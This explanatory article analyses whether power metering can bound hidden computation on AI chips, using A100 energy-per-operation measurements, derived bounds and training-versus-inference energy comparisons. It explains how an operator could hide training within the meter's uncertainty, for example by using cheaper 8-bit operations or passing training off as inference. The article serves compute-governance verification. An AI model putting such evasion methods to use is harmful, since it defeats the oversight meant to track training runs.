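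In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight that limit is. They assumed that the operator declares its work, that another method confirms the declared work ran, and that the meter is perfect and sealed. They then asked how much more the chips could have computed without pushing total energy above what the declared work alone could explain.

### Why the cost of an operation varies

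Part of a chip's power depends on its work and part does not. If F is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each one takes, and P₀ the overhead (the power the chip draws anyway, mainly through leakage, cooling and idle circuits), then

P = *r*F + P₀.

A verifier who knew *r* and P₀ could calculate F from the meter reading. But *r* depends on what the chip is doing. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors, so *r* is proportional to

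α × C × V²,

where α is the share of the circuitry that switches, C the electrical capacitance involved in each operation, and V the supply voltage. The operator controls all three, and a power meter records none of them separately.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory access. The energy used ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference.

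| What varies | Highest cost relative to lowest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times | Shorter numbers need less circuitry |
| Data values | 1.88 times | Zeros and repeated values switch fewer transistors |
| Memory access | 1.04 times | Data from further away passes through more circuits |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times (estimate) | Higher clock speeds need higher voltage |

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) also reports that an A100's power varied by up to 67% depending on the numbers in the matrices it multiplied, even when the matrices were the same size. Power also depended on where the values were in the matrix and how many of them were distinct.

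Memory access had little effect in this experiment because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. A fetch from main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as one from on-chip memory, so the effect should be much larger in decode, which does little arithmetic with each weight it reads. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes memory movement as a major use of energy in that stage.

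The voltage figure is an estimate because the computing centre did not let Kimpson and colleagues set the clock speed. *The Joule Point* (2026) gives some idea of what they could not measure. On each card it covers, the energy for one inference follows a U-shaped curve as the power limit changes, because each operation uses more energy at high settings, while the job takes longer at low settings and so accumulates more overhead.

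Different amounts of work can use the same energy. A hundred trillion operations at 2 pJ each and two hundred trillion at 1 pJ each both take 200 joules.

### Two limits on hidden work

Suppose a chip carries out C_dec declared operations and C_hid hidden ones in a period of length T. If *r*_dec and *r*_hid are their average costs and E₀ is the overhead energy, the meter records

E = *r*_dec C_dec + *r*_hid C_hid + E₀.

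The verifier knows C_dec, but knows the energy per declared operation only to within a range, from *r*_low to *r*_high. The overhead power is also uncertain by ΔP₀. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier must accept any total up to what the declared work would use at the highest energy per operation and the highest overhead.

Hidden work can use whatever energy lies between that maximum and what the declared work actually took. This gap is largest when the declared work and the overhead were both as cheap as possible:

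C_hid ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) C_dec + ΔP₀T] / *r*_hid.

Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a fraction of C_max, the number of operations the chip could do in the whole period at its top speed F_max in the declared number format. If *h* = C_dec / C_max is the share of this capacity that the declared work uses, the energy limit is

β_energy = *h*(*r*_high − *r*_low)/*r*_hid + ΔP₀/(*r*_hid F_max).

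The first term grows with *h*, because more declared work means more uncertainty about the total energy it uses. The second term is the same whether or not the chip is busy.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period and leaves at most 1 − *h*. If hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

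β_capacity = (1 − *h*)γ.

Hidden work has to fit within both limits, so the bound β is the smaller of the two. It is zero on a fully occupied chip, which has no time left, and low on an idle one, where there is little declared work to account for extra energy. The worst case for the verifier lies in between, where the two limits are equal. Writing the energy limit as *sh* + *b*, with slope *s* and intercept *b*, this happens at

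*h* = (γ − *b*)/(*s* + γ), where β = γ(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + γ).

### The bound for an A100

In the main example, declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. Hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the chip can process twice as fast, so γ = 2. It adds 0.51 pJ per operation, less than any figure in the 60 combinations, because a chip that is already running draws its overhead power with or without the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by adding different amounts of work to a fixed period and recording how much the energy rose.

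The overhead came from readings of the chip with no work running. They went from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after heavy use. Allowing 5% either way for measurement error gives a range 41.2 watts wide. The A100's published top speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14,

*b* = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26.

The two limits meet when declared work uses about 42% of the chip's capacity, where β is about 1.16. The chip then performs 131 trillion declared operations a second. The verifier's uncertainty about the power they use is 143 watts, and the overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 pJ per operation, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's capacity of 312 trillion.

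A bound above one means the meter reading is consistent with more hidden operations than the chip could have performed in the declared format over the whole period. This is possible only because 8-bit operations run faster than operations in the declared format.

The figure is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and no single job may be able to achieve all three. The 0.51 pJ was also measured on multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. Using measured speeds instead of published ones lowers β to 0.91. In a demonstration whose energy use matched that of honest work, hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would matter to a verifier.

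The figure may be too optimistic because Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter in the laboratory, whereas a verifier would use an outside meter. That meter would also record losses in the power supply and some of the cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and raise β.

The lowest energy per operation also sets a ceiling on how many operations a site could have run, whatever its operator declares. At 0.51 pJ per operation, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes at least 1.4 gigawatt-hours, so a site of A100s that used less cannot have crossed it. However, the ceiling can be well above the actual count. According to Morrison and colleagues, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model also took about 1.4 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and other equipment, but at six operations per parameter per token, that run comes to only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A 100-megawatt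 site uses 1.4 gigawatt-hours in 14 hours, so this check is useful only for small sites or ones that claim to be nearly idle.

### What more information would add

Kimpson and colleagues next calculated how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. The last column below shows how long 10,000 A100s would take to perform 10²⁵ hidden operations if every chip reached the given bound.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added step by step | β | Time to 10²⁵ hidden operations |
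|---|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 | 32 days |
| The cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured examples | 0.071 | 1.4 years |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 | 1.7 years |

The times are only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues did not derive a bound for a whole site, where the operator could divide declared work unevenly between chips. The comparison still shows why the assumptions matter. If useful work took as little energy as multiplying zeros, as in the first row, a restricted training run would be possible within about a month. Under the assumptions in the last row, it would be delayed by well over a year.

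For the second row, the verifier re-executes the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, and measures the energy used. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ then shrinks to the difference between the two sets of hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues assumed to be 0.05 pJ. Measurements from three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first, so the assumption is reasonable for identical chips. For chips from different manufacturers, the difference might be 0.2 pJ, which would make β about 0.54.

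Re-execution also helps only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the same work could use up to 1.5 times as much energy at a different voltage, and β would stay close to 1. The chip could report its clock speed through tamper-proof hardware, the site could lock its clocks under supervision, or an outside sensor could measure them. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these can be deployed today. Horvath and colleagues picked up a misleading clock signal with their antenna, which suggests that measuring clock speed from outside will need a good deal of work.

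Like Shavit's proposal, re-execution would also expose the operator's code and weights. A power meter is attractive because it avoids this intrusion.

The third row is an assumption about the operator's aims, and no measurement can confirm it. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of a trained language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text in two configurations. The layer used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, five times as much as multiplying zeros. They do not claim that all useful work needs this much energy. If an operator found useful work that needed less, the bound would rise again.

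The last step excludes the overhead of a cold card, since a chip that has been computing throughout cannot be cold. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound, and a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would reduce β to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also considered the case where the hidden work is training in 16-bit numbers. This assumption lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-execution and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it. They argue that nobody could pretrain a frontier model with 8-bit integers. But the assumption suits the A100 better than newer chips, on which training in other 8-bit formats is already practical. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses an 8-bit floating-point format to speed up the training of models with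 up to 1.2 trillion parameters.

### Does training need three times the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari are more hopeful. Because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, they conclude that it also uses three times the energy "for the same number of tokens processed". An operator could spread this energy out or train less, but could not make training's energy per token equal to inference's without giving up the weight updates.

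Total energy cannot distinguish training from inference unless the number of tokens is also known, and an outside meter measures only joules. If training used exactly three times as much energy per token as inference, the same reading would fit training on one million tokens or inference on three million. An operator could therefore pass off training as inference by claiming the larger number.

The factor of three is also a ratio of operation counts, and it applies to energy only if each operation uses the same energy in training and inference. That may be roughly true of prefill, which resembles the forward pass of training. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, prefill energy per token stayed constant as the batch grew, when padding was excluded. Energy per output token fell steeply, because a larger batch spreads the energy of reading the weights during decode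 over more tokens.

Energy per token varies widely in decode. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches could reduce energy per token by a factor of three to five. Qwen 3 32B on one B200 used 0.151 joules per token for ordinary conversation, with up to 512 requests at once, and 0.312 for long reasoning tasks, whose memory needs limited the batch to 128. Lower numerical precision did not always save energy. With batches of 8 to 16, models in an 8-bit format used 13 to 56% more energy than the same models at 16 bits.

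Measuring the same model in training and inference allows a more direct test. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that training OLMo 2 7B on 4 trillion tokens took 157 megawatt-hours, or 0.14 joules per token. They also had the finished model answer 2,400 requests on one H100 at three rates, with roughly 450 tokens per request, counting both prompt and answer. The Olmo 3 figures in the last row come from the reinforcement learning of the larger reasoning model and assume the system generated about as many tokens as it trained on.

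| Model and conditions | Training, joules per token | Inference, joules per token | Training relative to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, all requests sent at once | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.4 times |
| OLMo 2 7B, 8 requests a second | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.9 times |
| OLMo 2 7B, 1 request a second | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.1 times |
| Olmo 3 32B, reinforcement learning | 2.3 | 16.5 | 0.1 times |

Training used close to three times as much energy per token as inference only when the chip could process requests in large batches. At one request a second, inference used about eight times as much per token as training, because the chip read all the weights for only a few users at a time. The inference figures leave out the energy of keeping the model in memory between requests, so the true gap at low request rates is probably wider.

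In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the pool that generated answers used 85,817 kilowatt-hours, about seven times the 12,148 used by the pool that trained on them. If the system discarded many of the answers, it used less energy per generated token than the table suggests, but the totals are the same.

Knowing the number of tokens would help, and for a public service the records that Cankaya and colleagues propose to keep at a site's boundary could provide it. Those records would miss tokens that the operator uses internally. Even with a full count, the energy needed for inference remains very uncertain unless the verifier knows how the service grouped its requests. Suppose a verifier allowed OLMo 2 7B the 1.2 joules per token of the slow service, while the operator served its users in large batches at 0.06 joules per token. The difference would be enough to train on about eight tokens for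 every one served. Logs of when requests arrived would reduce this uncertainty by showing whether large batches had been possible.

The threefold argument is therefore most useful when the verifier already knows the model, the number of tokens and the conditions under which the chips processed them. If an agreement requires operators to declare all of these, verifiers could use the argument as a consistency check.

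Rahman and Tajdari's detection results do not depend on the argument. The second stage of their proposed two-stage classifier does not use absolute power levels. The total-energy features they added to catch disguises don't test the argument either, because total energy over a fixed-length window carries the same information as average power.

### The amount of computation and its type

Determining how much a chip computed takes different measurements from determining what kind of work it did. Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy over a period because, in their model, a detailed power recording adds no information about the amount of computation. The model lets the energy per operation and the overhead change from moment to moment, so a rise in power could mean more operations or operations that each use more energy. Real chips are more constrained because their power and clock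 speed can change only at limited rates. A verifier who modelled these limits might be able to lower β, but nobody has tested this.

Timing is more useful than total energy for identifying the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised most training with a coil that could not have measured total energy, and the detector that tracks a training run's rhythm in a facility's power draw ignores average power. Neither result conflicts with a β of 1.16, which concerns only total energy.

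Applying rules based on the size of a training run requires knowing both whether training took place and how large the run was. Detecting training doesn't show how large the run was, and an energy total within the declared range doesn't rule out training. But a reliable detector of training could also limit the amount of training, by limiting the time available for it. If 10,000 A100s trained for no more than a tenth of the time, they would need at least a year to reach 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, even at the chips' full published speed. This limit doesn't depend on the energy used per operation, but it holds only if the detector misses very little training.
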